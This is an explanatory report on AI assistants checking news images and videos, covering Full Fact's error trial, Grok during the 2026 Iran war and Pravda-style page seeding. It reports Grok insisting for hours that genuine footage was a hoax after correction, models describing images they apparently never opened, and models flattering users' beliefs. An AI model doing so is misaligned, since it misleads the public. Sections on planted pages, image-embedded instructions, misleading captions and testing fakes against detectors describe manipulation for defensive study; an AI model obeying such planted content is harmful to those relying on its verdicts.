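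Forgery means adding a watermark to a genuine photograph so that a detector reports it as AI-made. It gets less attention than removal, but it could do more damage because it makes positive results less reliable, and those are the only strong evidence these tools provide. Removal produces false negatives, and careful checkers already put little weight on negatives. With a forged mark, a politician who wanted to dismiss an embarrassing photograph as fake could cite a positive result from Google's own detector. No well-documented case of a forged SynthID mark has appeared in the news so far. If such cases became common, the figures in the middle column of the earlier table would fall, and fact-checkers would need to find the unmarked original before relying on a positive result.

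Opening detectors to the public makes both problems somewhat harder to manage, because anyone who can check a file without limit can keep changing it until the result flips. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one defence. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day. OpenAI limits how quickly developers can submit checks and forbids them to use repeated queries to remove or evade a watermark. These limits can inconvenience a newsroom on a busy day, but they are probably worth having.

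### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce and offer the public a free tool that checks whether content came from those systems. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026, which may help explain why several companies released detectors over the summer. Each tool has to recognise only its own company's output, and that is roughly all the available tools do.

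Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, also due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires providers of generators to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. Their marking methods must work with one another as far as is technically feasible, which could eventually help users more than another single-company detector. Anyone who publishes a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose it. The marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, so EBU Spotlight's summary that all AI-generated or modified content now needs a label in the EU is too broad. The duty may also start later for some tools, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give generators already on the market extra time. Article 50 does not itself require a free public detector.

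Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking in July 2026, and in October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the EU's AI Act. China has required hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files since September 2025. That requirement should cover some of the generators that SynthID doesn't, but taking a screenshot removes metadata labels.

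## Full Fact and Factnameh in 2026: how assistants depend on human fact-checkers

Often the best thing an assistant can do is repeat what a person has already found, for example when a watermark check finds nothing or an old video has a new caption. Two fact-checking organisations gathered evidence on this in 2026. Full Fact questioned assistants before and after publishing its articles, and Factnameh, which checks claims about Iran in Persian, looked at how often Grok cited it during a war.

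### Thirty-nine errors in five months

The Full Fact trial began in February. Just before publishing a fact-check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They asked the question again after publication. In August Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

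Each of the 39 is a list entry that can cover several models. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after.

| Model | Wrong answers before publication | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 were about pictures or videos. In 14 of these, at least one model accepted a fake as real. In July 2026, for example, a window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany and a passenger was nearly sucked out. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said an AI-made picture of the damage was real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* points out that the picture shows the whole window frame destroyed and broken glass on the seats, neither of which appears in the genuine photographs.

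In another 12 entries, the models misidentified footage that was not AI-made, including a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series. A video of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station in March circulated as showing the aftermath of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok and ChatGPT both placed it in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street. Gemini 2.5 Pro also called it an old video. On X, Grok first linked the fire to the current war and later described it as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Anyone comparing these answers might have taken the shared year as confirmation. But the models may have found the same irrelevant report, or some may have picked up Grok's public replies.

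In only one entry, a model said genuine footage was AI-made. The model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the video showed a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which people were sharing as an attack on Tel Aviv. The mistake may be more common than this suggests, because Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false, and a genuine picture with an accurate caption had little chance of entering the trial. Outside the trial, Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes Grok repeatedly telling a user that a genuine photograph of the same Glasgow fire was AI-made.

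None of these counts gives an error rate, because Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked or how many answers were correct. Sixty wrong answers would be 12% of the total if it asked all five models about 100 claims, but 3% if it asked them about 400. The ranking of the models is also uncertain unless every model received the same questions.

### What publication changed

Many of the errors disappeared once Full Fact's article was online. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did both models that had mistaken a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video for an election celebration. Grok stopped saying the picture of burning ambulances in Golders Green was real, and cited Full Fact's article.

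Five of the six later entries are errors that survived:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that an AI-made image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-made.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still placed a video of a September 2025 march in May 2026. Three other models had made the same mistake before publication and are not on the later list.
- Grok still accepted an AI-made video of a cost of living protest.
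- Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

The sixth was new. Grok had correctly said that Britain had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but had made up a remark by him. After publication, it dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Publication caused only part of the fall from 60 wrong answers to seven. An assistant's answers vary from one request to the next, as the replies about the airport clip showed, so some wrong answers would have become right on a second attempt anyway. If a model randomly gets a claim wrong a third of the time, asking again will correct two-thirds of its errors. Full Fact could have measured this effect by asking each question twice before publication. The stronger evidence that publication helped is that several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, as Grok had cited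 the Community Note in 2025.

The market fire shows that an assistant can get a video wrong even after fact-checkers have published a check of it. The false posts about Tel Aviv dated from 8 June. *Old UAE Fire Video Falsely Linked to Dubai Airport Drone Attack* (Alphonso, 2026), published on 17 March by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, had already traced the video to the city of Ajman in August 2020. Full Fact had also checked the clip when people were sharing it as a fire at Dubai's airport. Gemini may have searched for Tel Aviv and missed these articles about Dubai. But it repeated the error after Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE* had dealt with the Tel Aviv claim directly, so the search terms can't be the whole explanation.

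### What the companies said

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but objected that Full Fact had tested the models through the API, which software developers use, instead of the ChatGPT that most people use. It also objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image and video files.

The objection about links is serious, because some answers read as though the model had never seen the picture. Asked about an AI-made image of a rally in Wigan against the political party Reform UK, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". Such errors are weak evidence of how well a model examines images, but they show that it will describe an image it probably could not open. That is itself a fault, since people also paste links into chatbots.

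The Ryanair picture also contained a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. Anyone who uploaded the file to OpenAI's Verify page should have learned where it came from, but a detector cannot read a watermark from a link. Uploading the file to ChatGPT might not have helped, because Verify is a separate service.

The trial's results partly address the objection about the API. Grok made the Glasgow mistake on X as well, so the API did not cause that error. Grok and at least one Gemini model cited newly published articles, which means they could reach the web through the API. The trial can't show how much the consumer version of ChatGPT would have differed.

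Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel that does not represent how most people use AI. The age of the models did matter, and judging Google by its older ones would be too harsh. Gemini models appear in 21 of the 33 earlier entries, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, appears in only seven. But the general finding barely depends on the older models. Leaving out both 2.5 models would remove only four of the 39 entries, because another model also erred in the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made two of the six errors after publication.

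Google's best evidence was a retest of the same claims on the Gemini website, where it said the answers "consistently debunked" them. Full Fact had found Gemini models still wrong about three of the claims after the fact-checks were published, so the website seems to have done better than the API. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the results can't show how the website would have answered before they were published. To find that out, Google would have to test the website on claims that nobody had yet checked.

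X did not respond to Full Fact about Grok's errors.

### Grok's use of Factnameh in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. On the first day of the war, X users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ. Many wanted it to check claims about the fighting. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

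ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, whose findings ASL19 publishes. It lists three for 27 February, 147 for 28 February and 214 for 1 March. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. The early figures seem to be daily counts. If so, nearly two-thirds of the wartime mentions came in the war's first two days.

This is good evidence that an assistant can spread a small organisation's work much further than the organisation could alone. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during those weeks. Someone asking in another language could learn what a Persian-speaking team had established without knowing the team existed.

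ASL19 counted mentions but published no accuracy rate for Grok's replies, so the numbers don't show how often they were right. Mentions of Factnameh were also rare by comparison. On 28 February there was one for roughly every 12,000 mentions of Grok, although many of the Grok mentions had nothing to do with Iran.

ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, compiled during the war, describes several of Grok's mistakes. Grok identified footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran. An AI-made picture showed a missile with a message about "Epstein Island victims" written on it, which Grok read as "Death to Israel". Another AI-made video showed missiles raining down. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date when asked in English, but connected it with Gaza when asked in Arabic.

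Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, which would explain why the language matters. He advises asking narrow questions, such as what text is visible, instead of "Is this real?" This is sensible, but a narrow question can also get an invented answer, as happened with the misread missile.

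The list and the citation count are compatible, because neither is a random sample. ASL19 picked the errors for the list, and the count includes only replies that mentioned Factnameh. Together they show that Grok sometimes used a good source and sometimes made serious errors during the same war, but they don't show which happened more often.

### The school in Minab

Both kinds of answer appeared after a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The strike killed at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to a later count in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Genuine videos of the ruined building spread quickly, and so did posts claiming the videos showed older attacks in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

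*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) collects three accounts that Grok gave of one video. One was that the video showed the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. A user asked for proof, and Grok linked to an NBC News broadcast with quite different footage. When another user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowd, the smoke, the damaged building and a silver car "all match exactly". Grok told other users that the video came from an attack on a school in Kabul in May 2021. It told some users, correctly, that the footage was new and came from Minab.

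Grok may have already given some people the right answer when it gave others the wrong ones, as it had with the airport clip. Chandra puts the correct answer last, on 1 March, which would fit with Grok improving as news reports came in. But that answer refers to "today's bombing", which suggests that Grok wrote it on 28 February, the day of the strike.

Human checkers confirmed that the footage was genuine. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building in the video to a location in Minab. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) also found the footage authentic. It reported that Grok had falsely linked the footage to Peshawar, and noted that video from the 2014 attack there looks entirely different.

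The errors damaged the news organisations that had reported the strike accurately. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking team of Spain's public broadcaster, which said Grok "insisted on its mistake" for hours and called the media reports a hoax. Meanwhile, Grok had accepted posts from accounts that offered no evidence. Users used its answer to accuse the broadcaster of publishing a fake. The Spanish news agency EFE had the same trouble with a video it had just released, and a column in the newspaper Ara, *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), complained that the correction had not spread the way the error had. A record in the CIMPLE Explorer database (2026) shows that in Germany, the fact-checkers at CORRECTIV had to defend the broadcaster ZDF against a claim that it had shown the Peshawar attack.

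In Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrongly identified an AI-made image of parents leaning over body bags as the burial of the Minab children. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, had shared the image. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had done so "symbolically". Grok also labelled genuine footage of the same attack a hoax when responding to other people, so a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" can't explain both mistakes.

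### Why the first hours are the worst

An assistant has the least evidence about a new video in the first hour after an attack. No fact-checker has published anything, and news agencies may still be trying to reach the place. A search is likely to return posts arguing about the video and well-documented accounts of similar past events, which for an attack on a school would include those in Peshawar and Kabul. One of Grok's replies fits this explanation. It said that the news of the Minab strike came only from Iranian state media, and treated the lack of independent confirmation as a sign that the video was recycled.

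GPT-5 made a similar mistake about the Reuters photograph from Gaza, but this one is worse because anyone should expect a search for a picture taken 40 minutes earlier to find nothing.

According to ASL19, Factnameh began verifying material from Minab in the first hours after the strike. This probably explains why Grok's mentions of Factnameh jumped that day. Much of the other fact-checking took longer. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) came out on 2 March, although its reporter was scanning Iranian Telegram channels on the morning of the strike. DW published its check on 4 March and CORRECTIV on 5 March. By comparison, Wack and Warren found that Grok usually replies in about a minute.

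A calculation with invented rates shows how a delayed fact-check affects an assistant's answers. Suppose that interest in a clip halves every six hours, and that an assistant is wrong 30% of the time before a human check appears and 5% of the time afterwards. If the check appears after 24 hours, people have already asked 94% of their questions, and 28% of all the answers are wrong. If it appears after six hours, 17.5% are wrong. A fast check that the assistant can find may therefore do more good than a large improvement in the assistant's answers the following week. It also matters how many people will still write such checks if assistants replace the volunteers who used to.

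Tests that use established claims avoid this problem, which may be one reason their results look better. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported in August that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The results were mixed, but many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. An assistant can check a voter ID rule in government guidance, but there is no equivalent source for a video that appeared that morning.

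More reasoning doesn't seem to make up for missing evidence. In the research on written claims that Stanford described, it raised the models' scores by only 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Waiting for a human check doesn't help if the assistant then rejects it. In early March, a genuine video showed fires burning in the drainage canals along a Tehran street after Israeli strikes. Grok misidentified it as the 2017 Skirball fire in Los Angeles. Users wrote a Community Note and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, replied under the video, telling Grok to revise its answer to match the note. RTÉ reports that Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and repeated that the clip showed Los Angeles. Grok could also read its earlier answers in the public thread, and a model that treats its own answers as evidence is less likely to correct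 them. Starting a new conversation might have worked better than arguing.

Fact-checkers can make sure their websites don't block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. If a site blocks them, an assistant may be unable to read an article that would have corrected it. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. ASL19 recommends checking this setting and using ClaimReview, a standard format for marking which claim an article examines and what it concluded. Either step could help an assistant find a fact-check sooner, but neither would have helped with the Tehran video, where people in the thread were already correcting Grok.

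## Manipulating the assistant that checks

Most of the errors described so far happened without anyone trying to mislead the assistant. Someone who does try can alter the image or video, choose the text that accompanies it, or influence how people phrase their questions. They can also publish web pages, which the assistant can pick up as easily as a fact-checker's recent article.

The more people trust an assistant, the more a forger gains by misleading it. A forger who misleads Grok can get it to give a great many people the same wrong answer with no extra effort, while misleading a journalist produces one bad article. The assistant also gives the answer in its own voice, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares to laundering. People who would ignore a claim from an anonymous account may believe it from a chatbot.

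### The Pravda network

Planting web pages is the only method with well-documented cases. The main case is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in a NewsGuard audit. The chatbots debunked the claims 48.2% of the time and were inconclusive 18.2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. One claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, according to Gizmodo's *Russia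 Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was publishing more for AI models than for human readers. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, and John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech is evidence that someone had thought of influencing AI models this way, but not that it worked.

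In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the conclusion. "Grooming" means seeding the web with material so that models will repeat it. A "data void" is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever there is. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were referenced in 34 answers (8%), just four of which used the site to support the claim.

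| Type of question | Answers | Answers referring to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Part of the difference between 33% and 5% comes from the choice of questions and chatbots, and timing may also matter. The Truth Social question drew no Pravda references in April, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. NewsGuard's report had come out in March, so the companies may have fixed that answer, or coverage of the report may have supplied sources that were missing before. Either would make the April test a poor replication of the original. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it, but this seems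 to conflict with NewsGuard's separate figure of 48.2% for debunking.

Almost all the references to Pravda came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have referred to Pravda in roughly three out of ten. The other three chatbots faced the same shortage of reliable pages but seldom referred to Pravda, so the way each product searches for and selects its sources probably matters too.

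### What each explanation predicts

In their pure forms, the two accounts lead to different expectations.

| | Seeding the training data | Gaps in sources |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that go wrong | Many kinds, including well-covered topics | Mostly obscure ones |
| Effect of publishing more copies | More errors | Little, once one page fills the gap |
| Effect of a reliable article appearing | Limited until the company retrains the model | Errors fall as soon as search finds it |
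| Web search switched off | The model still repeats the claim | The claim mostly disappears |

The April 2025 results favour gaps in reliable sources as the explanation for which kinds of question go wrong. Full Fact's before-and-after trial also supports this explanation, although the claims it tested were unrelated to Pravda. In Huo's report on the NPR and NewsGuard test, Morgan Wack described a working paper that similarly found AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Asking the same questions with search on and off would be a clearer test of the competing explanations.

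But the two explanations are compatible when someone fills a gap on purpose. NewsGuard's complaint was about search results as well as training data, and Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without aiming at them.

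DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors using Pravda pages as sources. An assistant could repeat a Pravda claim it found on Wikipedia without opening a Pravda page.

### The 2026 retests

NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude in late April 2026. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that it repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to ordinary users' questions and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar questions. The network had grown to nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025.

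This is weak support for seeding by volume, because three answers are very few and Claude had placed first among ten chatbots in all those earlier audits, when the network was already enormous. A change in how Claude searched might better explain a sudden decline. A data void alone doesn't explain one of the errors either. Claude confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while crossing the river Tisza to avoid conscription, although Ukrainian officials had said in March that 70 people had died crossing all the country's borders since February 2022.

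Another error involved a fake video that carried the logo of the French magazine Le Point and claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Claude attributed the claim to Le Point, citing a Pravda page that did the same. When NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July, Meta AI also attributed the claim to Le Point and mentioned doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. The main danger of planted pages for someone checking a picture or clip is that the people who spread the fake can also supply the article that confirms it.

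The six chatbots in the July test still debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a harsher test by the British think tank Demos, which used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by both the EU and the US. Models from five companies all cited the group favourably at least once. Of the answers, 16.6% treated its claims as legitimate or endorsed them, 52% rejected them in some way, and 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model that was never the public ChatGPT. Several of the other models were also small or older, so the rate for current products is probably lower than 16.6%.

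### One planted page

These audits start with material that is already online, so they can't show the effect of a single page. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 topics with little or no reliable coverage and published one page of invented material about each. They then questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of 504 answers.

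The count includes answers that cited the page with a warning, so it doesn't show how often the assistant was persuaded. But only 27% of the answers that cited or used the invented material included a warning. By the paper's counts, about 22% of all answers passed on the material without one.

Planted pages on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided never appeared in an answer, while those on an established site often did. The planted pages did best on topics tied to breaking news, where their odds of success were about three and a half times the average. They did worst on loaded, conspiratorial questions, perhaps because the models answer those more cautiously. None of the topics was a viral picture, but a new picture of an attack usually raises questions about breaking news.

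### Altering the picture itself

Changes to a picture that a person would barely notice can greatly shift the numbers a model works from. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded altered pictures to the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a panda as a dog and, in another case, a pizza as elephants.

These are hand-picked demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works. Getting an assistant to name the wrong animal is also different from getting it to accept a fake photograph. A forger would gain little by using the method on an assistant that already accepts nearly every fake clip, as GPT-5.5 did. Making a genuine photograph look synthetic would be more useful. Reposting might undo some of these fine changes, since it also destroys the traces that detectors look for.

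Visible text is a cruder method, but it survives reposting. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports the largest test of misleading words placed in a scene, in which the accuracy of 99 models fell by an average of 26%. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a smaller drop, from 17.05% to 12.56% across five models. Those models were looking at altered versions of familiar things and were mostly wrong even without the misleading text, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A place name or a channel's logo looks normal on news footage, and the invented news badge that misled trained detectors in RA-Bench was plainly visible.

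Text in a picture can also contain instructions for the assistant. A model receives this text together with the user's question and can't reliably separate material to examine from instructions to follow. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), the most effective embedded instructions worked 64% of the time, but only 18% of the time at the least visible setting. Making an instruction harder for people to spot can therefore make it less likely to work. ASL19 says that bad actors are already planting content and instructions to steer assistants. But the evidence on tampered images so far comes from laboratories, and the published fact-checks of wartime fakes don't describe hidden instructions in the pictures.

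### The words around the picture

The clearest evidence that text can reverse a verdict on authenticity comes from medicine. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on genuine and AI-edited X-rays and skin photographs, each with a short patient record. The researchers varied only the line stating the image's source. When that line named an AI editing tool, accuracy on genuine images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, fell from 97.6% to zero on one set of chest X-rays.

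A line naming a hospital had much less effect. It barely changed the averages, partly because many models already classified most of the fakes as real. But among the few fakes they had caught, it reversed 46% to 75% of the verdicts, depending on the collection. If the same holds for news pictures, a false "made with AI" note would be an easy way to discredit a genuine photograph.

A reliable record of how someone made an image is better evidence than the image's appearance, and Content Credentials are based on this principle. Relying on the label was therefore partly reasonable, but anyone can type a line of text, and the models treated it as if its origin were established. An assistant needs to distinguish a signed record from an unsigned claim before giving weight to either.

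False descriptions can also change what a model reports seeing. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired each of 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense with a sentence describing what one would normally expect. They told the models to give the picture priority. They also tried a two-step method, in which the model first described the picture without the sentence and then compared its description with the sentence. The table gives the share of correct answers.

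| Model | Picture only | Picture and false sentence | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's score collapsed, but it was the only model that did worse with the false sentence than without any. The others may have benefited from the instruction to trust the picture, or from a hint about which detail was in dispute. Even GPT-5.1's result depended on which model wrote the sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the originals. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68%.

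### The question, and the wish to agree

Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three footballers in a picture, but both answered two when the user hinted that there were two.

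A user's mistaken belief can also change how the model describes what it sees. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs of this for use in grading a model's reasoning. One is that the model describes visual features in a way that fits the user's belief. Another is that it reaches the right answer from the picture, then abandons it without citing new visual evidence. If a user types "this is obviously AI, isn't it?" and the model replies with a list of suspicious shadows, the user could easily mistake that list for an independent finding.

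Estimates of how often models give way to users vary widely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which, when users stated an opinion, models agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that one round of misleading persuasion lowered models' performance on questions about pictures by more than 48.2% on average. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) used a stricter standard, counting only cases where a model reversed its own opinion after learning that the user disliked it. Rates ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models gave way less. That fits NPR's experience in July, when it asked six chatbots "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six rejected the premise.

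None of these studies measured how a leading question changes an assistant's verdict on whether a news photograph is real. The closest evidence comes from the medical labels, but those were false records rather than opinions.

A forger can influence the words people use to ask about a fake. If a caption says a clip shows a missile strike on an airport, people will ask about the missile strike. Guerra and colleagues tested the effect of such wording by adding phrases from the planted page to neutral questions. The page then appeared in 39% of ChatGPT's answers, up from 29%, and it also appeared more often in the other two models' answers. They also compared tones of voice, with 168 answers for each.

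| Tone of the question | Planted page appeared | Material passed on without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 25% |
| Enthusiastic | 34% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 15% |

Sounding doubtful did little to keep the page out, but it made warnings more common. It isn't a safe habit with pictures, though, because a model that tends to agree with its user might respond to the same doubt by calling a genuine photograph fake. This experiment couldn't test for that error because every narrative in it was invented.

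### Trying out a fake in advance

A forger can upload a draft to a public assistant, read the verdict and the reasons for it, fix the flaws and post only a version that passes. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 40% of fakes in the test by Yu, Zhang and colleagues. If each new draft had an independent 40% chance of passing, a forger would need 2.5 attempts on average, and at least one of five drafts would pass 92% of the time. Drafts of the same scene share many flaws, so a forger may need more attempts than this.

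Most published detection rates come from tests on fakes that nobody had selected for their ability to fool the assistant. They therefore overstate how well the assistant would catch a forger who tries drafts on it and releases one that passes. Because the assistant's answers vary, a draft that passes once may fail the next time, but the forger can test it repeatedly. The uploader of the airport clip, who dared viewers to check it with Grok, would have run less risk of exposure after testing it privately a few times.

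People who plant pages can test them on the assistants in the same way. Guerra and colleagues questioned the models daily until the answers stabilized, and their entire study cost $1,080. Usage limits slowed them but didn't stop them. There seems to be no documented case of a forger testing a news picture this way, but private tests would leave no trace outside the AI company's logs, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

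### Defences and their measured effects

Telling a model to be careful does little. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, telling models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and telling them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Chiu and colleagues told MedGemma to ignore the source line, which corrected between 1.8% and 28.3% of the verdicts that the line had reversed. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which used written sources, found that no model fully kept an unreliable document out of its summary when told to disregard it.

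Keeping the text away from the model works much better. When MedGemma judged the image alone, it recovered between 91.8% and 96.5% of the reversed verdicts. Chiu and colleagues' full method, which also checks whether blanking out the suspicious line changes the answer, recovered at least 99.2%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the defence works. The 488 affected chest X-rays in one collection match the number of genuine ones that MedGemma had originally got right, so a system that called everything real would have scored 100% on them. The method can remove the influence of a false label, but the model must then rely on its own judgement of the image, and it was poor at catching fakes.

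Lai and Huang's two steps help for a partly different reason. GPT-5.1 already scored 63.7% using both steps with the false sentence shown from the start. Hiding the sentence during the first step added another 20.5 points. For Kimi-K2.5, hiding it lowered the score by about five points, so a company would have to test this method on its own model.

A company can screen images for embedded instructions before the model answers. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of a forbidden request in the model's internal activity. In tests on two models, it missed none of the embedded commands. But the miss rate doesn't show how many harmless pictures it would flag, such as screenshots of posts, which are full of text.

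Blocking known propaganda sites, the obvious defence against planted pages, catches only a minority of the material. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in several languages. The blocklist caught 35% of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported them. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Language models that read each page did considerably better. On a measure that combines missed pages with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 and the blocklist scored 0.39.

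An assistant can't reliably make up for choosing pages poorly by reading more of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), retrieving more documents let in more planted evidence and did more damage on one collection of claims, but made little difference on another.

Some developers also clean their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's domains and other sites under EU sanctions. That should help against seeding, but it can't stop a model from finding a new page through search. If gaps in sources cause most of the trouble, reliable articles on neglected subjects will help more. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill such gaps in advance, and that they pass warnings about thin results to the chatbots that rely on their search.

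## What a verdict does to the person who asked

A wrong verdict does most of its harm once somebody believes it. Psychologists studied how people respond to faulty machine advice long before chatbots existed, notably in aviation. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. They distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

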